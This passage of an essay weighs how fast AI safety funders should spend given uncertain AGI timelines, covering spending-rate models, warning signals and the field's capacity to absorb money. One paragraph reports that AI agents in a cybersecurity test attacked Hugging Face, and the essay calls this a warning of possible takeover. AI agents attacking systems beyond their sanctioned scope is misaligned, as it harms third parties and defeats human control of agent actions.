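The view also depends on MacAskill's belief, which he develops in the essay series *Better Futures*, that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is only 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, but doubling the quality of the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 16%. If those futures were already 90% as good as the best one, the expected value would be 72%. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 90%, whereas making those futures perfect would raise it only to 80%. Donors who expect survival to lead to a future far short of the best therefore have much more reason to focus on how good the future will be.

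Such donors also have less reason to hurry, because AI labour could later help them work out what a good future would be. In a 2025 conversation with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill complained that companies are trying to build AGI without any picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings. He admitted that even he, a moral philosopher, has "no clue" what that society would look like.

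Many critics of the plan put more weight on survival. Denkenberger, commenting on Carol N's essay, noted that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. A fund that reaches its full value only after the danger has passed is of little use to donors who think AI is likely to kill everyone unless people do more to prevent it.

Even donors who care mostly about the quality of the future can't assume that they will be able to influence the important decisions later. The first countries or companies to control very powerful AI might decide within months how to share power, who owns resources in space, and what rights AI systems have. Advice that arrives later may no longer change those decisions, even if it is cheap and good.

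## The case for a raised but steady rate: what the models recommend

A funder who doesn't know whether AGI is three years away or thirty could spend a larger share of its capital each year than foundations usually do, and keep the rest invested. Two models of AI safety spending support this approach. In Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), the toy model mentioned earlier, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year. Cook and Corlouer arrived at rates of about 5% to 35%. These rates are generally well short of giving everything away at once, because Dickens's funders want some money left after AGI and, in Cook and Corlouer's model, a rushed year of spending achieves very little.

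### Money left over after AGI

In Dickens's model, funders decide once every ten years how much of their capital to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, which allow values several times the median but make enormous ones very unlikely. If the funders have bought enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives, and the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money they have left. Otherwise everyone dies and the outcome is worth zero.

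If AGI has even odds of arriving by 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. Funders should reach that peak within a few decades of 2050 and slow down if 2050 passes without AGI. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and only 1–2% afterwards.

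An earlier draft of the model gave leftover money no value, and funders spent a much larger share each decade, including 100% under some conditions. The model now values leftover money logarithmically, which rules out spending everything. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a world where humanity survives but the funders have no money left would count as infinitely worse than extinction. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the model can ever recommend spending everything, whatever funders believe about AGI.

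An example with invented numbers shows how much the best share to spend depends on how leftover money is valued. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive at the end of the decade and the funder has $1 billion. There is a 50% chance that $1 billion of research would be enough to make AGI safe, and a 32% chance that half as much would be. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend all of it. If leftover money is worth the logarithm of the number of dollars, the funder should spend about 91%, which reduces the chance of survival to 47%. Merely counting the money in millions of dollars instead lowers the best share to about 77% and the chance of survival to 43%.

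One commenter objected that an altruist shouldn't make this trade. Humanity's survival matters so much more than the size of a fund that the funder should maximise the chance of survival, as in the earlier draft. Dickens answered that if money can only buy AI safety, funders should obviously spend a lot on it. He wanted to know whether short timelines would still call for faster spending if money had other uses, and he found that they would. So that finding doesn't depend on the logarithm, but the rates of 3% and 5% do, and a funder who agrees with the commenter should regard them as too low.

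The rates are also low because Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and on any scale, so a funder who waits loses nothing unless AGI comes first. High returns strengthen the case for waiting in this model. When another commenter asked about building up a workforce instead of a fund, Dickens tried a growth rate of 20% a year, starting from 1% of the capacity needed. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to put everything into growth and do no research until 2050.

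### Research and influence

Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. Their funder wants only to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, and can buy two things. *Research* includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models. *Influence* is control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal contacts or policy.

The funder's capital M grows at a rate r and shrinks with yearly spending on research (x_R) and influence (x_I). That spending builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I:

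dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) + λ_I·I

The exponents η_R and η_I set how quickly returns diminish within a year. Cook's guesses are 0.3 and 0.2, so doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. The exponents α_R and α_I describe whether further progress takes less money as the stock grows. Cook sets α_R to 0, because he can't tell, and α_I to 0.3, because a good reputation makes it easier to win trust.

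Both stocks lose value over time, so λ_R and λ_I are negative. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as methods go out of date, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it, which c(t) represents. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

The two stocks together determine *preparedness*, S:

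S = [γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research and ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. With Cook's values of 0.6 and 0.3, a funder with 100 units of research and 100 of influence has a preparedness of 100. With 200 units of research and no influence, preparedness is 36, because safety methods do little good if AI developers don't use them.

If AGI arrives at time t, the probability that it goes well is

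Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This gives an S-shaped curve, where l sets the steepness and S₀ is the preparedness at which success has even odds. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2% for other disasters that would make the work useless. The published page has two apparent misprints. It omits the "1/" from the formula for Q, which would give probabilities above 1, and it subtracts the negative λ_I, which would make influence grow on its own.

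Because the curve is S-shaped, a funder's best spending rate depends on how rich it is. If l is 0.1, one more unit of preparedness adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success when that chance is 10%, but 2.5 points when it is 50%. A rich funder can spend fast and soon reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one does better to save until it can afford to get there. With ten times the starting capital, the best spending rate is much higher, and U, the measure of success, about doubles.

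### What a rushed year buys

In the model, the main reason not to front-load is that research output grows only with the 0.3 power of annual spending. Suppose a funder has $1 billion for research, and ignore interest and the ageing of research. Spending it all in one year produces 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9 units. Spending $100 million a year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units each year, which matches the one-year total after two years and reaches five times that total after ten. Front-loading therefore produces more research only if AGI arrives in less than two years.

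Cook's 90% range for the exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The slower funder catches up in about fifteen months at 0.1 and in four years at 0.6. Paying for ten years of work now carries much of the same risk as holding on to the capital, because most of the money would still be in the recipient's account if AGI came in year two.

The same exponent reduces the value of waiting for high returns. Ten times the budget buys only twice as much research in a year, and a hundred times the budget buys only four times as much. The tenfold to hundredfold growth that MacAskill and Davidson discussed on the Forethought podcast would matter much less in this model than in their view, because they expect AI labour to let funders use huge sums quickly. Cook and Corlouer don't model AI speeding up safety research, but they expect that leaving it out makes little difference to their results.

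Their formula also doesn't allow for extra spending to do harm. One commenter doubted the recommended rates because reaching them would mean lowering the standard for grants so far that the money might backfire. Cook replied that the model assumes gradually diminishing returns, while the commenter seemed to expect returns close to zero or even negative. The commenter agreed, and suggested that lavish spending could give donors a bad reputation, or that donors might already be funding every project worth funding. If either is true, the best rate is lower than the model implies until there are more good projects.

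### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three forecasts of AGI and three levels of difficulty. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best plan does than spending 4% a year forever, split equally between research and influence.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Even odds by 2040 | Even odds by 2050 |
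|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 10% | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 4% | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

It is unclear what rates the model produced for the hard cases, because Cook and Corlouer report them inconsistently. They give the rate for even odds of AGI by 2040 as 8% in one place and 6% in another, and the rate for 2050 as 5%, 6.5% and 9%. For the medium case with even odds by 2040, their text gives a gain of around 30%, but their table gives 14.9%. They also claim in their summary that gains over current spending are 15% to 50% in most cases, but only three of the nine gains in their table are above 15%.

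Spending at a high rate may bring only a small gain. In the hardest case with the shortest timeline, funders should spend 35% a year, but this beats the 4% plan by only 12.3%. One more unit of preparedness raises the chance of success from 4% to only 4.2% in the hard case, but from 25% to almost 29% in the easy one. A funder who thinks AI safety is very hard therefore loses less by getting the rate wrong.

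The recommendations also cover very different policies. Cook assumes that capital grows by 20% a year at first, so a funder who spends 5% a year keeps getting richer. A funder who spends 35% gets poorer every year and, without that growth, would spend nearly three-quarters of its money in three years, so "steady" does not describe that policy well. Carol N's advice, which came to 10–18% a year without growth, is close to the rates for the medium case with later AGI. The 1.5% a year implied by MacAskill's draft is below every rate in the table.

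Cook and Corlouer also considered funders who plan for a different AGI date than the one they expect. Someone who expects AGI soon might think it is too late to help in that case, and save in case AGI comes later. The model only occasionally supports this. The chance of success has to be low now but able to rise steeply within a few decades, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. Conversely, a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend fast if influence is essential and will soon wear off or become too expensive.

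They present a second model as further support for spending faster. In it, the funder has assets that grow, such as skills, trust and money, and can use them up on work that helps at once but loses its value within a few years. The best plan uses up at most about 3% of these assets a year if there are even odds of AGI by 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if there are even odds by 2030. These figures exclude money spent on training people or building organisations, so they are hard to compare with a foundation's spending rate and only weakly support the higher rates in the table.

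### When the inputs are uncertain

The model has about forty inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he added a Monte Carlo simulation to account for this uncertainty. He replaced single guesses with ranges of values for almost all the inputs, had a computer draw many random combinations, and looked for the plan that did best on average.

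If funders must keep one spending rate forever, the best rate is 4–6% a year. If they can change it once, in 2030, the best is about 8% until then and about 6% afterwards. Cook called these results preliminary because the simulation used few samples.

The earlier plans beat a constant 4% rate by up to 39%, but 4% is now within the range of best fixed rates. Part of the difference comes from forcing funders to keep the same rate for decades. Even so, the advice is much milder for a funder who is unsure of the inputs than for one who is sure that AGI will come around 2030. Since Cook and Corlouer put actual spending in 2022 at 3% or less, the check still supports an increase. It doesn't support spending a third of the money each year unless the funder has good reason to be confident in a short timeline.

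### The effect of a fire alarm

The rates in the table are for the case where no warning comes. Cook and Corlouer also modeled the fire alarm described earlier, which never goes off by mistake and lets funders know exactly when AGI will arrive. They set its length at half a year because they guessed that if the leading AI company had built AGI but held it back as unsafe, a less cautious competitor might be six months behind.

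In the model, most of the gains reported earlier, 36% from a six-month alarm and 56% from a one-year alarm, come from the warning itself, so they are a weaker reason to save for an alarm than they appear. Cook guessed that money would buy little extra research at such short notice, so he lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. With the same stock of earlier work, a funder with a hundredth of the money would then still produce 79% as much new research during the alarm. For influence, where he used an exponent of 0.1, it would get 63% as much.

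Cook assumed that doubling the research done before the alarm makes research during it 23% faster, while doubling the money saved makes it only 3.5% faster. This helps explain why adding an alarm raised the best rate of spending beforehand. Cook and Corlouer suggested that an alarm also raises this rate because, like extra starting capital, it moves funders closer to the steep part of the curve, where each unit of preparedness adds more to the chance of success.

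Cook's note on the Monte Carlo check seems to contradict this. The check included an alarm, and he wrote that leaving it out would probably raise the recommended rate. The check's settings may explain the difference. In the check, money was as effective during the alarm as before it, so under his original exponents, doubling savings would speed up research by 23% instead of 3.5%. This makes saved money much more useful, which gives funders a reason to hold some back.

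Both statements can therefore be true. An alarm favours early spending if early work makes last-minute money more productive, and it favours saving if last-minute money is productive anyway. Cook didn't run the check without an alarm, so his note is an untested prediction. To know which effect is larger, funders need evidence about what money can buy at short notice.

### A result that depends on the unit of money

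The economist Philip Trammell, known for his work on patient philanthropy, thought the model took broadly the right approach but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His main example was the comparison between spending before and after the alarm, whose result changes depending on the unit used to measure money.

Suppose funders spend $800 million a year on research. That is the rate at which they would spend a fifth of Cook's starting capital of $4 billion over a year, or a tenth of it over six months. The model raises this number to the power 0.3 in ordinary times and 0.05 during an alarm:

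| Unit | Ordinary times (exponent 0.3) | During the alarm (exponent 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 469 | 2.8 |
| Millions of dollars | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Cook chose the lower exponent because he expected worse results from spending during an alarm, but its effect depends on the unit used to measure spending. If the unit is millions of dollars, the same spending achieves about a fifth as much as in ordinary times. If the unit is dollars, it achieves less than a hundredth as much, and if the unit is billions, it achieves slightly more. An exponent below 1 always makes returns diminish, but the model would need a separate constant to set how effective the first dollar is.

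Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the mistake doesn't affect them. He had also counted money in millions, so the lower exponent still made spending during the alarm less effective, as he intended. For a future version, he planned to use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the returns during the alarm by a constant.

His reply shows that this mistake doesn't affect the table of spending rates. But the size of the 36% and 56% gains still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The Monte Carlo check seems to avoid the problem, since it uses the same returns before and after the alarm. In a later comment, Cook called the treatment of the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he had not calculated corrected results.

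### One funder or many

Trammell's second criticism is that the model assumes one funder controls all the money for AI safety. With several funders, each has to consider what the others are doing and how they might respond. The problem then becomes a game, and Trammell warned that it quickly becomes too hard to solve as one adds realistic details. He uses a simple game in his own work, which partly explains why his conclusions differ from the model's.

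A foundation can't read its own spending rate straight from the table, because that rate depends on how much other donors give. Suppose the best plan for the whole field is to spend 12% of $4 billion, or $480 million a year. If other donors already give $400 million, a foundation with $1 billion needs to add $80 million, or 8% of its capital. If they give only $100 million, it needs to add $380 million, or 38%. And if they cut their giving by as much as the foundation adds, its extra grants won't raise the total.

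Cook conceded the point was fair. He had started the project for donors who want to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with one main funder. He thought AI safety donors as a whole had similar enough goals for the model to treat them as a single donor. Trammell agreed that this might be good enough.

The assumption that donors follow a common plan was easier to accept in 2022, when Cook and Corlouer estimated that Open Philanthropy had provided two-thirds of all past spending. The new donors may disagree too much about what counts as useful work to follow one. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post about AI safety funding, guesses that 17% of the founders' shares and 14% of the staff's will go to AI safety work that it considers good. One commenter on the post expected Anthropic's donors to fund technical research, but thought they should be trying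 to pause AI instead.

### Inputs that have dated

Cook's estimate of available money was out of date within weeks. He counted $32.3 billion of wealth behind effective altruism, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He assumed that at least $4 billion of the total was for AI safety. If 15% of the money was for AI safety, as he supposed, about $2.3 billion would remain without Bankman-Fried's fortune.

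The growth rate also depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook estimated growth of about 20% a year by comparing the 2022 total with $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried, it was only about 6%. In Cook and Corlouer's model, both a smaller budget and slower growth lower the best spending rate, whereas in Dickens's model high returns were a reason to wait. Faster growth probably raises the best rate in their model because a funder who expects to be much richer can afford to aim for the steep part of the curve now. Even with growth of only 5%, their best rate was higher than actual spending.

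Since then the sums have become much larger. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates that more than $100 billion in today's money will eventually be available for AI safety, about 25 times Cook's figure. It puts giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, or 1.6% of the expected capital. That is a lower rate than in 2022, even though the field spends far more. The comparison is a little unfair because donors can't yet sell many of the shares. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by 2024 it was committing $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, and it has substantially increased its giving since.

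The model also treats the growth of donors' money as unrelated to when AGI arrives. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and company donations all depend on the same few AI companies. If AI progress slows, donors may have less money but more time to spend it, and if it speeds up, they may have more money but less time. A plan with one fixed growth rate can't account for this.

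Forecasts of AGI have changed as well. Cook's middle case matched the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was 2040 in October 2022, and he soon said he hoped to update the model with shorter forecasts. His shortest case gave a 50% chance of AGI within eight years, which for a funder in October 2026 means by 2034. Anyone who now expects AGI by 2030 has a shorter timeline than any in the table, and would probably get a higher spending rate from the model if nothing else had changed.

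### Newer models

Dickens returned to the subject in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), where he considers his own donor-advised fund, which may hold most of the money he will ever give. This time he assumes that money is useless after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. He wants to give the same amount every year until then, but he doesn't know when it will come.

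A simplified version, not Dickens's own, shows the trade-off. A donor who gives too slowly may still hold much of the fund when the singularity comes, while one who gives too fast may run out years before it. Suppose the good done each year grows with the square root of the gift, and the fund earns nothing. If the singularity has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the donor does best by spreading the money over about twelve years, giving 8% of the original fund each year. At 20%, the best period is six years, and at 50% it is two. As a rule of thumb, the money should last nearly twice as long as the donor's median estimate of the time until the singularity.

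*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* supports spending more now while keeping a large reserve. It estimates that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money, assuming that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually while investments double each year. Most of the $100 billion or more could then buy computing time for AI labour during the intelligence explosion. But the post's guess is that an extra million dollars for nonprofits today does nearly four times as much to prevent an AI takeover as a million set aside for computing time, or about one and a half times as much with better investments. The post describes these estimates as very unstable, but they support spending more now than the field does.

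Donors don't have to fund all safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should pay for the computing power that safety research needs, and when. In its model, safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger, much as research does in Cook and Corlouer's model. Cook and Corlouer had expected their model's biggest weakness to be that it left out research paid for by others, especially if AGI is far off. If AI companies pay for enough of this work, donors' timing will matter less.

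A spending rate also has to fit what the field can use. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) built a scenario in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders hold about $300 billion. Annual funding for a strict definition of AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field could responsibly use $0.92 billion that year. The field's capacity wouldn't catch up with the available funding until 2033. The 2028 funding is 2.3% of the capital, partly because much of the capital goes to other causes. Chuzeville doesn't present the scenario as a forecast, and its results depend on uncertain share prices and guesses about how fast the field can grow. Spending 5% of the capital a year on AI safety, the lowest rate in Cook and Corlouer's table, would come to $15 billion, which is about what the field could use by 2035 in Chuzeville's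 scenario.

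## Whether a heads-up would come, and whether the money could be used in time

A real warning is unlikely to be as reliable and exact as the fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model. A foundation that plans to spend everything after a heads-up is betting that it will recognise one and can then turn billions of dollars into useful work before AGI arrives.

### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argued that no clear warning will come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting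 with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. People were watching each other to see whether it was all right to look worried.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to be more like smoke, which is "always going to be arguable".

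Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one three years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. These stories show that experts can be badly surprised, but he picked them to make that point, so they don't show how often it happens.

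One commenter on the essay compared AGI's arrival to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls. If AGI is like that, a 5% yearly chance stays at 5% until the year AGI arrives, and even a perfect forecaster couldn't give a heads-up. A warning is possible only if AGI depends at least partly on progress people can measure.

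MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that people who won't act without an alarm will, on average, do nothing until "it's essentially over". The lack of a public alarm matters less to a foundation than the lack of clear evidence, because its trustees can spend without waiting for everyone else to agree. They may still fear embarrassment, and their grants may achieve little if governments and AI companies aren't yet willing to act.

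### Many weaker signals

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace takes Yudkowsky to mean that no future development will make it common knowledge that people can worry openly about AGI, but argues that such worry can become acceptable gradually. Alarms also give cautious people an excuse to leave and lend authority to a course of action. Weaker evidence, such as surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at about 5%, can do some of this. People took precautions over the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA without any single moment at which worry became acceptable.

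Those examples are good evidence that societies can respond to a danger without an alarm. They are less encouraging for a foundation that plans to hold its money until a one-year window opens, since a gradual change in opinion could take longer. Grace also suggested that people could build fire alarms for AI. One reader replied that this was the real lesson, because a warning that everybody recognises rarely appears unless somebody has paid to set it up.

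In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra doubts that test scores will be enough to warn that AGI is near, because AI systems soon reach the top of each test and researchers then write a harder one. The strongest signal would be AI companies making discoveries much faster than before, which she called "very late" but "very clear". For earlier signs, companies could publish their best internal test scores every three months instead of waiting for a product launch. They could also report how many of their code changes AI both writes and reviews.

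Companies have reasons to keep such figures secret, because competitors may copy a company that reports rapid progress and investors may worry about one that reports slow progress. If one company were far ahead, it could keep its best systems for itself and sell weaker ones, leaving outsiders unaware of how close AGI was.

However, much of the new philanthropic money belongs to people who work at AI companies, and they might see signs of AGI months before anyone else. But now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, American law forbids its staff to sell them based on important information that the public doesn't have. They may therefore be unable to sell their shares until the news is out.

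### What 2026 has shown

AI companies now publish some of the measures Cotra wants. Several chief executives have claimed that AI writes around 90% of their companies' code. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

That is a steep rise, but it is hard to predict a date from it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how fast research is going. If AI instantly did the tasks that had taken up 26% of a project's working time, and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only about 35% faster.

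People who follow the evidence closely still disagree about it. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in early July, Rob Wiblin reviewed seven major pieces of evidence from the year. He argued that one of the biggest open questions is why AI does so much better on well-defined tasks than on messy real work. Researchers have tried to measure the gap by having AI systems run a café and a shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

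Insiders have also become blunter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #185*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that AI was advancing rapidly while alignment fell behind and systems became harder to monitor, and he called for cooperation to slow down. A public warning from a senior person at a leading company makes it easier for others to speak up, as Grace's argument would predict. But Pachocki's warning was mainly about danger, and a funder deciding when to spend also needs to know how much time is left.

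The July attack on Hugging Face has the same limitation. It happened during a cybersecurity test, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The forum essay *Alone again* called it as clear a warning of a possible AI takeover as anyone could reasonably have hoped for. Another, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, said that society was "still mostly not waking up". Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room is a fair description of that reaction. One commentator worried that even if governments responded, they would treat the attack as a computer security problem and miss the larger danger.

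The attack also shows how a warning might stay hidden. *The swarm* argues that the public might never have heard of the attack if Hugging Face hadn't come forward, and *AI #185* mentions an earlier incident that OpenAI chose not to disclose. If AI suddenly sped up research inside a company, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Large funders did change their plans in 2026, but the reasons they gave were mostly about money. According to the Associated Press, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in late July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to "spend faster". Its large increase for GiveWell that month rested mainly on the new funding it expected. In October, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5% of its shares, and suggested AI's effect on jobs as one use for the money. Neither funder's plan was a contingent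 spend-down, which was reasonable because nothing had happened to show that AGI would arrive within a known, short time.

### Acting on a signal that may be false

An example with invented numbers shows why a funder should be careful with an imperfect signal. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given year. A certain signal appears early in 80% of the years in which AGI follows, but also in 10% of the years in which it doesn't. Out of 100 such years, we would expect the following:

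| | AGI follows | AGI does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No signal | 2 | 81 | 83 |

The signal appears in 17 of the years, and AGI follows in 8 of those. So even though the signal precedes most arrivals of AGI, the chance that AGI is coming that year is only 47% when it appears. A funder who spent everything whenever the signal appeared would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

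A 47% chance is still a good reason to spend much more. In the earlier two-period model with square-root returns and 5% growth, the funder should spend 77% of its capital now if the signal appears and 50% if it doesn't. It should keep the other 23% because the signal is slightly more likely to be false than true, and a funder that has spent everything would have nothing left to spend the following year.

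The risk of a false alarm also grows over time. If AGI does not arrive for ten years, there is a 65% chance of at least one false signal in that time. A foundation that spends everything at the first signal would then probably run out of money before a real one came.

To be 90% confident, the funder would need a signal that appears in only about 1% of the years without AGI. It could instead wait for two signals of the original kind, which together would raise the chance of AGI to 88% if they were independent. But most signs of AI progress come from the same few companies and advances, so a second signal may add little to the first.

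Waiting for confirmation also leaves less time to spend the money. If good projects can absorb $100 million a month, a funder who acts twelve months before AGI can spend $1.2 billion well, while one who waits until three months before can spend only $300 million. Cotra's clearest signal, faster discovery inside the companies, may well come too late for most of the money to be put to good use.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the funder buys in response. A funder that pays for safety research two years earlier than planned still has the research, while one that spends its whole endowment on a year of pain relief has helped people but has nothing left for later years. It is therefore reasonable for a funder to respond to a weak signal by bringing forward grants that would be worth making anyway, but to demand much stronger evidence before spending everything.

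Funders may instead wait too long to spend. Wiblin told Cotra that if he ran a large foundation, he could imagine "dithering for a long time" for fear of spending $10 billion on an intelligence explosion that never came. Cotra thought this was quite plausible.

### How much money the field could use

Even if the heads-up is real and the trustees believe it, they need somewhere to send the money. One estimate from early 2026 put the total available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic shares, with $40 billion as another reasonable figure. AI safety nonprofits were then spending about $1 billion a year. The least valuable grants were already several times less effective than the average grant, and doubling the field's spending would roughly halve their effectiveness.

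If each doubling of annual spending halves the good done by the last dollar, returns are logarithmic, as in Carol N's argument. Going from $1 billion a year to $16 billion takes four doublings, so the last dollar would do a sixteenth as much good. This extends a guess about one doubling much further than its author did, and a sudden rise in spending could have worse results than a gradual one.

Experience at Coefficient Giving is more encouraging. One of its grantmakers reported that his team had tripled its staff within a year and tripled its grants, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same, even for its weakest grants. This suggests that a shortage of people to find and check projects had limited spending more than a shortage of good projects. Funders can fix a staff shortage, though probably not in a few weeks.

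### Selling shares, approving grants and hiring people

Much of the money can't be spent yet. According to the Associated Press, many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a heads-up came in December 2026 and AGI followed three months later, most of their money would become available too late to use.

The money's value is also uncertain. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported that Anthropic listed on 19 November and that its shares had fallen below their listing price within a week. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they can withdraw those pledges. After a public heads-up, many donors might try to sell shares in the same few companies at once, which could push prices down just when they needed the cash.

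The largest funds have their money in shares too. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. He estimates that Anthropic's new fund would hold $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion, or $75 billion at the company's listing price.

Anthropic's fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, which lets it give to charities or pay people directly. Foundations must pay out a minimum share of their assets each year, but this fund doesn't have to, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. It could therefore spend its money quickly or hold it indefinitely. Anthropic would decide which, and its leaders would be exceptionally busy if AGI were months away.

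Grantmaking itself takes time. Cotra said that at Coefficient Giving, a fairly junior employee would usually spot an opportunity and persuade a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior. A grant could go through as many as four layers of approval. She said that spending a billion dollars on one line of work might need a different process, but she didn't know what it would look like.

AI safety also has few grantmakers, between 30 and 60 by one count. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in 2025 with three people investigating grants, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 60 grantmakers could handle $2.8 billion a year, and spending $10 billion within six months would take more than 400 grantmakers. Making bigger grants would require fewer people, but each mistake would waste more money.

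The organisations that receive the money also have to hire. Cotra said that more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went on salaries. One proposal is to offer senior researchers at AI companies $500,000 to $1 million a year to move into safety work. Hiring a thousand of them at the higher figure would cost $1 billion a year, which a foundation could afford. But they would have to resign, join a new team and choose a project, and by then a six-month window might be half over. Using AI labour instead could avoid this delay, if companies are willing to sell it. Cotra expects they will be at first, because she thinks several companies will be competing closely then.

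### What a dollar would buy in the window

Money that arrives in time may still buy less than usual. Cook and Corlouer give several reasons to expect this. People might panic and coordinate badly. The most useful technical work might happen inside secure laboratories, where only a few researchers have access to the most advanced systems. AI companies might become more suspicious of outsiders who want to influence them. And a high salary means less to someone who thinks the world is about to change completely.

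They also see reasons why money might buy more. Researchers would know what AGI looks like, so they wouldn't have to prepare for many different kinds. Funders could carry out plans they had made in advance, and take risks that would normally damage their reputation. Staff might work harder, and people who had ignored AI safety might start to listen.

Overall, Cook expected worse returns, especially for research. He also thought frightened people would look for organisations they already trusted. If so, a funder would do best to support such organisations for years before the window, since a few months of funding couldn't build that trust.

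Some work can't be hurried, however clear the situation becomes during the window. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases. AI might design better equipment in days, but people would still need factories and raw materials to make it.

Giving cash to poor people is easier to expand because it needs few experts. GiveDirectly's recipients need mobile phones, which cost about $15 each. The charity spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, and in 2026 it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones. If it gave $1,000 each to a million households, phones would add only $15 million to the $1 billion cost, but the charity would have to obtain and distribute a million of them. A new scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI would face a different obstacle. The New Indian Express quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits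 at Cornell University, as saying it may be hard to identify who has been affected.

### Earlier attempts to give fast

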